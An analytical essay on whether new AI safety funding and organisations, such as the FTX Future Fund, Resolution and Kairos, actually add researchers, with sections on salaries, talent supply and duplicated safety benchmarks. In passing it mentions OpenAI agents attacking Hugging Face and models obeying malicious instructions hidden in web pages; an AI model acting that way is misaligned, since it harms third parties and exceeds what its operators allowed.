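The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, by the end of the year, but shut down when FTX collapsed that November, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

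The fund's staff published an unusually frank report halfway through. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for only 76 of them, worth $20 million. The money went out in three ways:

- The staff found and made 25 grants worth about $73 million.
- More than 100 regrantors, outsiders with budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, made 168 grants worth about $31 million.
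- An open call attracted more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund supported 69, worth about $27 million.

The staff had expected the best of their own grants to "largely get funded anyway", and they reported that their experience was pretty consistent with this. These grants made up more than half of the money, so by the fund's own account a good deal of it went to projects that had other options. The regrantors did better, with most of their grants going to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended him for a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, and he went into biosecurity policy instead of taking a job at a law firm.

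This is fairly encouraging for AI safety, because regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants and the staff made only one. But a project that the Future Fund's staff hadn't heard of may have been well known to another funder. The staff were also judging their own programme after a few months.

Open Philanthropy increased its grantmaking in 2022, the same year the Future Fund was active. If the new fund had mainly displaced other funders, Open Philanthropy might have cut back instead. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports more than $650 million in grants across all causes, Open Philanthropy's largest total up to then, and a significant expansion of its longtermist grantmaking, which included AI safety. It may still have expanded less than it would have without FTX.

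FTX's collapse is more informative, though it is a messy experiment. Some grantees never received all the money they were promised. Others had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and depositors. Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for replacement funding if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or community building. It said it would consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants.

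Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, described two ways other donors could help. They could contribute to Open Philanthropy's own effort, or ask it to forward applications for them to choose from. He described the first option as "effectively funging us", meaning that the donor's money would replace Open Philanthropy's rather than add to what applicants received. The second option could add money, but only if the donor backed projects that Open Philanthropy would have rejected.

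Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. One of its replacement grants gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research on how neural networks generalise. It also gave a total of $753,162 to individuals whose career changes the Future Fund had been supporting. Grants to organisations are listed separately, and there seems to be no published total for all the replacement grants. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the collapse had "left a sizable funding gap" in AI risk and pandemic prevention, so it evidently did not think other funders had made up the loss.

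The funding gap left by the Future Fund's collapse does not prove that its money had been mostly additional. If its grants had only saved Open Philanthropy money, Open Philanthropy could have spent those savings on the grantees after the collapse, but its own assets had shrunk. They fell by half around this time before recovering half of the loss. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) gave the fall in Meta's share price as one reason for supporting a smaller percentage of projects, along with the growth of the field and of Open Philanthropy's own spending. Nobody can say how much of the gap Open Philanthropy would have filled if its assets had not fallen.

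In November 2022 Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades, so it could have replaced every FTX grant by making fewer grants later. Instead it raised its standard for everyone, which meant that projects with no connection to FTX could lose money because FTX had failed. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the 76 AI grants, and one would miss part of this damage. It would count an FTX grantee who found a new funder as a survivor, even if another project went without funding as a result.

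### Evidence from ordinary donors

Economists have better data on whether new appeals take donations from other charities. The data come from studies of disaster relief and schools, so they are useful for comparison but aren't evidence about AI safety.

Deryugina and Marx (2021), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tax data to study how deadly tornadoes affected donations from places more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, where people had heard about the disaster but had not suffered from it. Households there increased their giving by more than $1 million for each person the tornado killed. Charities in the same places did not lose donations, and the results were precise enough to rule out a loss to other charities of more than 16 cents for every extra dollar donated.

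Appeals can also change when people give. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) followed individual British donors' gifts to disaster relief and to other charities around major disaster appeals. The appeals raised total donations and affected the timing of gifts to other charities, but did not reduce those gifts overall. In a study of only a few weeks, a change in timing could easily look like a gain or a loss.

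Meer (2017), in *Does Fundraising Create New Giving?*, studied a situation closer to that of a new fund choosing among projects. On DonorsChoose, an American website, teachers ask the public to pay for classroom materials, and sponsors sometimes offer to match donations to certain requests. Whether a request qualifies depends on features such as its subject, so Meer could compare qualifying requests with similar ones competing for the same donors. Matching increased donations to the qualifying requests, and he found no sign that the others lost donations, at the time or later.

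All three results suggest that people's charitable budgets are flexible. A household that gives $100 after a tornado can spend $100 less on something else. The results are probably relevant to employees of AI companies who are starting to donate, but much less so to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were early signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth. For donors like them, a new fund may change when they give and who chooses the grants, without much effect on how much they give in their lifetimes.

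Large funders also watch one another more closely than ordinary donors do. Professional grantmakers routinely check whether somebody else will cover a cost, which few people do before donating to a tornado appeal. Displacement is therefore probably more common among AI safety funders than among ordinary donors, though nobody seems to have measured it. The charity studies mostly measure whether donors take money from one cause to give to another, and they don't measure whether a funder withdraws from a project once someone else has paid for it. They also average over thousands of households, which is a poor guide to how a funder will react when it expects to provide more than half of the money.

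### Money from AI company shares

The largest source of new money may be people and foundations that own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of this a year would come to $37 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger rounds this up to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Most of it would presumably go to causes other than AI safety, but a twentieth of the $37 billion would match the $1.85 billion that the 13 funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

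The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Ransohoff notes that annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster. To reach that amount, donors would have to pay out about 13.5% a year. If valuations halved and donors gave 5% a year, annual giving would be about $9 billion.

Ten per cent looks high for the first few years. The OpenAI Foundation's promise of $1 billion in a year is less than 1% of the $130 billion stake it reported in October 2025. The foundation is still hiring, so it may speed up. But if all the donors gave away 1% a year, the total would be $3.7 billion. A twentieth of that would be $185 million, which is less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Longview Philanthropy together expect to give this year.

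Much of this giving also has to wait until the companies go public. When Smith interviewed Berger in late August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to list later in the year, and the $40 billion forecast assumed that they would. A listing would make it easier for employees to sell their shares, but it wouldn't require them to donate the money or to choose AI safety. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the money would come through it, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

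The prospect of new money is already affecting existing donors. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. In an explanation quoted by EA Funds, Coefficient said it expected more money in future, both from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and from other funders, and wanted to create projects that later donors could take over. EA Funds argues for a similar surge in AI safety. If Coefficient did this, the expectation of new donors would increase research before they gave anything, because Coefficient would spend sooner. Some of the new donors' money would later go to keeping those projects running, though, so it would add less research than the size of the grants suggests. If the listings then disappointed, the projects would need a new funder when other donors might also be poorer.

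TNW makes a related point about organisations that investigate AI companies. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, and that money came mostly from a Facebook fortune. If groups like Redwood come to rely on donors with shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, their budgets will shrink when AI share prices fall, even if outside investigators are needed as much as before.

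## Does a new organisation bring new researchers?

More money leads to more research only if people are available to do the work. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn argued that many were. He had recently started Apollo Research, an AI testing group, and was hiring at the time. Many more candidates met a reasonable standard than he could take on, and he thought those applicants alone were enough to start a handful of new organisations. Apollo had no long track record, so he expected that better-known groups were rejecting even stronger people.

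Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every place. The lower figure roughly covers those who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher figure adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. If the higher figure is right, most of the surplus people would still need someone to train them.

He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate, that it rested partly on figures he couldn't publish, and that having just started an organisation made him biased. Rejections are also a poor measure of how many people a field is failing to employ. Suppose 100 people all apply to the same five organisations, with 20 posts each. Every organisation rejects 80 applicants, even though the field has a post for each person.

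Hobbhahn also thought the field had to grow much faster. He compared it with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000, and concluded that a field of 100 to 500 people needed to become roughly a thousand times larger. He wrote that existing organisations might manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would probably require new ones. If technical staff keep growing at McAleese's trend of 21% a year, tenfold growth takes about 12 years. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak, because most of its workers built and ran plants by following a design, and nobody has a design for safe AI that 100,000 people could carry out.

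Hobbhahn has a better argument, based on what the new organisations' staff would otherwise do. Some rejected applicants could try independent research, but people with families or established careers rarely accept the risk, and most people work better in a team. Others would stay at technology companies, perhaps on teams that make AI more capable. If a new organisation employs these people and then fails, they can take what they've learned to another safety group. Hobbhahn therefore thought that very little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed. This is convincing for people whom no other safety group would have hired, but much less so for the founders and first senior staff, who usually have other safety jobs to choose from.

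### Who would supervise them?

Some people who disagreed with Hobbhahn thought the field was short of good research agendas, or of people able to lead one. Others thought it was short of mentors. Either shortage would explain why organisations rejected good applicants, because they would have had nobody to supervise them.

Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a junior group could start by extending somebody else's work. He knew people without leadership experience he would trust to lead a team of three to ten. He said many of the best mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good salaries, plenty of computing power and little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations, he argued, would give more people the chance to become mentors. He cited Redwood Research as evidence, saying it had trained many talented people even on the harshest view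 of its research.

Suppose the field has 10 research leads, each supervising four junior researchers, and another 60 capable juniors without jobs. One lead leaves to found an organisation and hires four of the 60.

If the old organisation can't replace the lead, nobody supervises the four juniors who stayed behind, and the field still has 50 researchers in working teams. If the organisation promotes one of the four to lead and hires another junior to fill the gap, the field has 55. All five extra researchers come from the unemployed 60, which is what Hobbhahn wanted.

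But if the old organisation had a junior researcher who was ready to lead, it could have promoted that person and opened a second team without anybody leaving. So the new organisation deserves credit for the five extra researchers only if something had stopped the old one from growing.

Magdalena Wache, replying to Hobbhahn, suggested what that might be. She used to think that enlarging existing groups was better than founding new ones, because they already had managers and administrative staff and because more people could work together. After talking to a few people at safety organisations, she concluded that growth was much harder than it looked. A larger organisation is harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of all the others. She also noted that companies rarely encourage people to work part-time and then hire more of them, as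 they might if coordination were easy.

A few conversations aren't much evidence, and companies have other reasons to prefer long hours, such as the cost of recruiting and training each employee. Still, her account fits growth figures given in 2025 by someone who helped build the training programme MATS. Applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. If both trends continued for two years, the number of applicants per working researcher would double. Applications to be a mentor were growing even faster, at 2.2-fold a year, so either mentors were becoming less scarce or many of the people applying weren't suitable.

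Another objection was that a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, and they find jobs anyway. In that case, employing thousands of rejected applicants wouldn't add much. But this assumes that employers can recognise exceptional researchers from an application, often before those people have done any safety research.

### Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, is the best recent case because it is large and its founders have been fairly open about whom they are hiring and why. They want to find reasons to trust a superintelligent AI system before anybody trains one, by combining mathematical theory with experiments and using AI to speed up the research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described the launch as researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from the research group Timaeus joining together. The new group was then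 called Sequent (Irving explains the change of name in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Resolution's launch announcement names seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came with two colleagues from its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four were Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, and his colleagues Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. More researchers from both organisations joined them. All seven founders already worked at safety organisations, so Resolution had added nobody to the field when it launched.

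Timaeus merged into Resolution, so its eight FTEs on McAleese's list only changed employer. The UK institute might have lost Irving even if nobody had founded Resolution, because he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced research directors to apply for his old job.

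Nobody seems to have announced a successor to Irving. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that the institute had appointed a director, Henry de Zoete, and a chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, but neither is Irving's post. In the same month, the institute was still offering its alignment team's help to researchers with grants from the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that the team had run. The team therefore probably still exists, though it is unclear how many people have left or how many of them the institute has replaced. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so losing ten would be a small reduction, but it would matter more if those ten were the people who knew how to choose and advise alignment projects.

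Resolution later hired five researchers to study agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a mind reasons, makes decisions and understands itself. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to communications and policy in 2024. Some of MIRI's supporters worried then about what would happen to its agent foundations researchers. One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter hoped the team would find good operations support or another nonprofit to sponsor it. In this field, Resolution may be giving researchers a stable place to work more than it is taking them from a rival.

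Three years earlier, Hobbhahn had named work by two of the people now at Resolution as the kind of research that deserved more than $500,000 for a year. He cited Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, and a project of Hänni's. Hoogland's work grew into Timaeus, and Timaeus brought in Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. This is close to what Hobbhahn hoped for, a small new group that attracts somebody from outside the field. But Murfet was already a gain from Timaeus, so crediting him to Resolution as well would count him twice.

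### How many people will Resolution add?

The founders plan to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff two years after the launch. But according to an advertisement for operations staff, the organisation expects to have more than 60 people within six months.

Suppose Resolution grows to 60 people. Timaeus's eight FTEs, the three founders from the UK institute and the agent foundations team of five account for 16 of them, and as far as one can tell, these 16 would have worked on safety anyway. The field gains 44 people if Resolution fills all the remaining posts from outside the field, 22 if half of those hires come from other safety groups, and none if all of them do. Each figure would be higher if the movers' old organisations replaced them with people from outside the field.

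Resolution's founders expect to recruit some of their researchers from other safety groups. They write that funders are struggling to spend their money partly because experienced researchers for founding teams are scarce, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. They call the possible harm to younger researchers unwelcome and are looking for ways for other organisations to reduce it. Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers, but only after recruiting more experienced ones.

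In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said he was looking for engineers and for very strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. He argued that few of the best people in these fields had worked on alignment, and that somebody good at inventing definitions might make progress within a year, without decades of theory. If Resolution recruits such people, it will add researchers whom Hobbhahn's rejected applicants couldn't easily replace. There is no public list of its hires since the first open round, so it is too early to say whether it has recruited them.

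Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving gives it a reason to hire quickly, because $52 million of the $160 million depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. The announcement doesn't define hiring success. Unless the grant agreement does, hiring a physicist who has never worked on safety would count the same as hiring a researcher from Redwood, though only the physicist would certainly add to the number of safety researchers.

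In 2023 Hobbhahn suggested a starter package for new groups of up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year's salary, computing, office and food. The largest such package would cost $1.5 million. Resolution's unconditional $108 million would pay for 72 of them, or 360 people for a year. The comparison is unfair to Resolution, since its grant will probably last for more than a year and it expects to spend heavily on computing. But the same money could fund either a few dozen experienced people with large budgets or hundreds of newcomers, who might need more supervisors than are available.

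### Why not stay where they were?

The founders could have kept their old jobs and collaborated, or joined an AI company. They give several reasons for doing neither. Those reasons matter because moving researchers to a new organisation can make their work more valuable, even if it doesn't increase the number of researchers.

The first concerns how often people exchange ideas. Timaeus studies what happens inside a neural network as it learns, which may show when to intervene in training. The UK institute's team worked on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, which may show what to reward. The founders argue that each approach fills gaps in the other. If separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six chances to learn from each other.

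A large organisation also has practical advantages. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that lack good security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. The founders also expected to raise money more easily together. They set out to raise $100–150 million, and Coefficient confirmed its grant six weeks after the first conversation. Easier fundraising is a strong advantage for the people in a large organisation, but it may just mean that smaller groups find it harder to get funding. Resolution says it will recommend smaller groups to funders and has a small budget for regranting.

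The founders think the AI companies' safety teams have settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. Irving used to believe that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company, where researchers could use the latest models. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this a bad take and blames it on having had his "AI lab blinders on". He thinks groupthink is one reason the companies' safety work covers such a narrow range of strategies. The founders also want to be free to warn people loudly if they find alignment is harder than the companies believe.

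Wache's objection to large organisations applies to Resolution, whose structure is partly an attempt to answer it. A handful of research directors will each choose their own staff and topics and report to Irving. The founders hope this will keep Resolution as focused and easy to coordinate as a small team. If this works, Resolution will operate like several small organisations that share computing, security and fundraising. But the teams may be too independent to exchange ideas as often as the founders want.

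Much of the case for Resolution therefore depends on the quality of its research, which can't be judged from the number of researchers or the size of the grant. If the theory turns out to be useful, moving 16 people would have been worthwhile even if nobody new had joined.

### Where do people come from?

Much less information is available for most organisations. A useful record would show each new employee's last job and whether the old employer refilled it. Nobody seems to have published one for a large AI safety organisation.

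According to an earlier list of leaders from the UK's AI Security Institute, its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer had led OpenAI's governance team. Irving and research director Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. So the institute took some of its leaders from existing safety work and at least one from a part of government that had little to do with such work. But leaders are a poor guide to the rest of the staff, because organisations tend to fill senior posts with people who already know the subject.

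The same people often appear in different organisations. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining the UK institute. He then founded Resolution. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* describes a similar path. Before working at the UK institute, Holness-Tofts built a recruitment service for 80,000 Hours that made more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance, and he co-founded a research training programme called LASR. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, had worked at the UK institute and then at the think tank GovAI. If four organisations each announce hiring the same person over several years, the field has gained only one researcher.

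More evidence is available about people entering the field. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 to bring talented people into AI safety, identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organisations after attending its programmes. Its staff used an AI agent to look up past participants and then checked each case by hand. They believe Kairos was the main reason for a large share of these moves, because many of the 80 had no contact with any other safety programme and surveys before and after the programmes also support this.

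Eighty is a substantial number in a field of about 1,100 FTEs, but some of those people would have found a safety job without Kairos. And if an organisation had one vacancy and would otherwise have hired another newcomer, Kairos changed who got the job, and perhaps how good they were at it, but not the number of researchers. The training programme and the organisation that offers the job can both take credit for the same new researcher, so adding their figures together would count that person twice.

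The number of people who want to join is growing. SPAR, a Kairos programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly. Staff also think that their most promising participants, who may be only the top tenth, now take about five to nine months to have an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. That is not far from Hobbhahn's guess that many people could contribute within half a year if somebody trained them.

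So there seems to be a surplus at entry level in 2026, perhaps larger than in 2023. Far more people outside the field might join it. About 60,000 researchers attended AI conferences in 2022, according to a reply to Hobbhahn. Universities could also take on some of this work if more professors started safety groups.

### What higher pay buys

A new organisation can attract people by paying more. Resolution says it pays well above what is normal for nonprofits and universities but can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It advertises salaries for research engineers that run from $236,000 at the lowest grade to $930,000 at the highest for in-person work, and from $141,000 to $738,000 for remote work. In *Researcher (expression of interest)*, the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit that works on theory, offers most people $150,000 to $400,000. The jobs aren't quite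 the same, and AI companies can pay engineers very high salaries, but the gap is large enough to worry other nonprofits.

Pay is rising for other staff too. Kairos offers $140,000 to $195,000 for senior posts, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Resolution advertises an operations job in Berkeley at $198,000.

The effect on research depends on where the recruits come from. Resolution offers a salary of $670,000 in its second-highest grade, which may persuade an engineer to leave a product team at an AI company. That adds a safety researcher. If the engineer comes from the company's safety team instead, the number of safety researchers stays the same, although the research may become more independent. If a smaller nonprofit has to raise everybody's pay to keep its staff, it can afford fewer people.

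If a funder doubles the amount it gives for salaries and average pay rises by 40%, its money pays for only 43% more people. These figures are invented, but Goolsbee found the same mechanism in American science. In AI safety, engineers can move in from the rest of the AI industry faster than anybody can train a new physicist, which should limit the rise in pay, but experienced alignment theorists are much harder to find.

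Researchers can suffer when funding grows quickly and then slows. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then growth slowed sharply. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, concluded that the rapid rise and subsequent slowdown had caused substantial adjustment problems for researchers. A laboratory with a large new grant takes on students and junior scientists, who need jobs and grants of their own a few years later. If the budget has stopped growing by then, many of them can't find any. Freeman and Van Reenen also thought that the extra money had failed to fix long-standing problems that put young people off scientific careers.

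The NIH took five years to double its budget, whereas Coefficient's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 alone. AI safety is tiny compared with medical research, so it may be able to draw in people more quickly. But a sudden stop would hurt it in the same way, especially if a few donors supply most of the money. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended giving more grants to younger researchers, partly because doing research trains people, and younger people have longer careers ahead in which to use that training. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years won't find this convincing. Resolution's founders think it may arrive soon, which helps explain why they prefer people who need little training.

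Established scientists can also change subject, but this is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how medical researchers responded when the NIH offered money for work on particular topics. Persuading a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a lot of money. But the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which Myers thought might more than make up for the extra cost.

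Recruiting a mathematician to AI alignment might take even more money than redirecting the scientists in that study, because the change of subject is much larger, although a mathematician has no laboratory to rebuild and some people will accept less money to work on a problem that worries them. Murfet gave up tenure, which few people would do for a modest rise in salary. Resolution's high pay may therefore be good value if it attracts several more people like him, but poor value if it mainly raises the salaries of the same few theorists.

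### Founders

With Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is betting that founders are scarcer than anything else. Aviation has accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving argues that AI needs institutions of its own, which somebody would have to start. It is inviting founders to apply, using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, and arranging pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It is looking for entrepreneurs who care more about solving a large problem than about making large profits.

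Its claim that top talent is the bottleneck and Hobbhahn's claim that talent was going to waste are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| People | Supply | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who could contribute with training | More than there are places | Hobbhahn; Kairos's application figures |
| Experienced researchers for founding teams | Too few | Resolution |
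| Generalists, who run projects and programmes | Too few | Kairos |
| Founders | Too few | Coefficient Giving |

Everyone in the last column has an interest in the answer. Hobbhahn had just founded an organisation, Resolution is recruiting, and Kairos trains the generalists it says are scarce. The claims aren't fully independent either. Coefficient is giving Kairos $50 million over two years, and Kairos says that Coefficient's staff substantially shaped its strategy. But Resolution admits, against its own interest, that its recruiting may harm other groups, so the shortage of experienced people is the easiest of these claims to believe.

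A shortage of senior people can cause a surplus of junior ones. In the earlier example, 60 juniors had no job because there were only 10 leads. Adding another 60 juniors would not increase the research done, whereas adding one lead would put that lead and four juniors to work. This is a good argument for looking for founders, as long as they add to the number of leads.

Tailwind will add research leads if it finds them outside the field, or if it persuades capable people to lead a team for the first time. It may add none if it persuades an established research lead to leave a functioning team. A founder also has to raise money, hire people and deal with lawyers, so the field may lose much of that person's research for the first year or so. The referral bounty is the same in each case unless Coefficient chooses to pay more for outsiders. Scouts who work in AI safety probably know more people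 inside the field than outside it.

A founder doesn't have to be a researcher. Someone who has built a company might run an incident investigation body better than an alignment theorist would, and nobody would have to leave a safety research job to found it. Tailwind is most likely to add to the field through founders like this, and Kairos's shortage of generalists also suggests this. The new body would still need technical staff, and if it wanted experienced people, it would have to compete with Resolution for them.

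## How much work is duplicated, and when is that useful?

A new organisation can hire all its staff from outside the field and still add little if they repeat what another group has already done. In the invented example of a new institute, needless repetition took up a fifth of the time left after overhead. Nobody knows the real share for AI safety, and it is hard to define because some overlapping work is useful.

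Two groups may run the same study because neither has heard of the other. This unknowing repetition is mostly waste, since the second group would probably have done something else if it had known. Two groups may also know about each other and race to publish first. Replication is a deliberate repeat of a study to check its result. Or several groups may try different methods on the same problem. Such parallel attempts aren't duplication in the strict sense, because the groups do different work, but they can look like it to a funder who reads only the first page of each proposal. (Two funders can also pay for one project, but that doesn't repeat any research.)

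A project can change from one of these kinds to another. If a team learns halfway through that someone else has published the same study, it can turn the rest of its work into a replication. A team that loses a race to publish may also confirm the winner's result without meaning to.

### Has anyone measured it?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much AI safety work is duplicated. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers or grants in a sample repeat one another, or surveyed researchers about how often they have found out too late that somebody else was doing their project.

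The nearest substitute is a yearly review of what safety researchers are working on. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), started from the premise that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why", including which ideas people had abandoned or renamed. If that was accurate, it must have been fairly easy for researchers to repeat each other's work without knowing it.

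The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into about 70 research agendas. The reviewers spent about two hours on each. Some agendas are far more crowded than others:

| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---:|
| Attacking current models to see what they do (red-teaming) | 57 |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 44 |
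| Testing what models are capable of | 34 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 33 |
| Scientist AI, a design for systems that predict but don't act | 2 |

These numbers show where people work, but not whether they repeat each other's work. Fifty-seven red-teaming papers could be about 57 different weaknesses. The counts also contain mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, pointed out that the three outputs listed for its agenda had correct links but invented titles.

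The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also groups agendas by the problem they might help solve. It lists 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown. The grouping is the reviewers' best guess, but if it is roughly right, much of what looks like overlap is researchers trying different methods on the same problem.

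The reviewers didn't try to measure overlap, and their experience suggests it would be difficult. According to the site's *Methodology* page, they tried grouping similar papers automatically, but it didn't work well. One paper can also belong to several agendas. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the reviewers looked harder.

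The same page lists 18 other reviews, maps and taxonomies of AI safety. Some, such as a reading list for self-study and a funder's call for proposals, serve different purposes. Still, listing who does what may be one of the field's more heavily repeated tasks, and MATS has since commissioned another census.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study used keywords to sort papers and researchers into safety (for example, deceptive AI systems) and ethics (for example, biased decisions). Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

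The communities also share some interests. Ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to know why a model gives the answer it does. People who rarely write together may well repeat each other's work without knowing it, though they can still read each other's papers. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the communities are, but not how much work is duplicated. They also left out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research first appears.

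Measuring duplication properly wouldn't be very expensive. Researchers could pick 200 recent projects at random, find the most similar earlier work for each, and ask each team whether it knew about that work and, if not, what it would have done differently. Manifund's grants database could supply a similar sample of grants. The main difficulty would be that teams may be reluctant to admit their project was unnecessary.

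### Forty tests for one kind of system

The overlap is easiest to see in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions for comparing AI models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that can act, for example by sending emails or running code. Only two of the 40 date from 2023. Their developers worked largely independently and used incompatible scoring. The benchmarks cover many of the same risks but still leave gaps, and far more of them test outside threats, such as malicious users, than problems that arise within the agent.

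If the benchmarks were true duplicates, they would rank models in much the same order. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them and found no sign of agreement among the rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, no better than chance.

This is only weak evidence that the benchmarks aren't duplicates, because the four tests covered three kinds of risk, so at most two of them measured the same one. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so there is no reason to expect tests of those two risks to agree. To find duplication, one would have to compare several benchmarks that are meant to measure the same risk. If they agreed, most of them would be redundant, and if they disagreed, at least some of them would be poor measures of that risk.

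In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the questions in five public collections of harmful or risky prompts, rather than the scores. They sampled prompts from each collection, converted the text into numbers that represent its meaning, and grouped similar prompts into six clusters, such as self-harm, illegal weapons and privacy. The collections shared many topics but differed in emphasis, with one concentrating on privacy and another on self-harm. Two used much longer prompts than the other three. The collections seem to overlap partially, although two prompts about the same topic can test quite different behaviour, and five collections are a small share of those available.

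*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It classed 170 of them, or 81%, as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Another test of known risks would probably add less than another test for unforeseen behaviour.

One good reason to keep making tests for familiar risks is that AI companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions in an old benchmark. A new set of questions can then be worth having even if it tests for the same risks. That justifies replacing benchmarks now and then, but it doesn't explain why developers would need 40 incompatible ones at once.

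### When is a second team worth having?

Suppose a team has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem. A second, independent team with the same chance raises the probability that at least one succeeds to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51, a gain of 0.21. A third would add only 0.147. If the second team would have a 0.25 chance of solving another equally important problem, it should work on that instead.

Having a second team may also produce an answer sooner. Suppose both teams are certain to succeed, and each is equally likely to need one, two or three years. A single team takes two years on average. The faster of two independent teams takes about 1.56 years on average, so adding the second team saves a little over five months. In a field that expects AI to advance quickly, five months might matter a lot.

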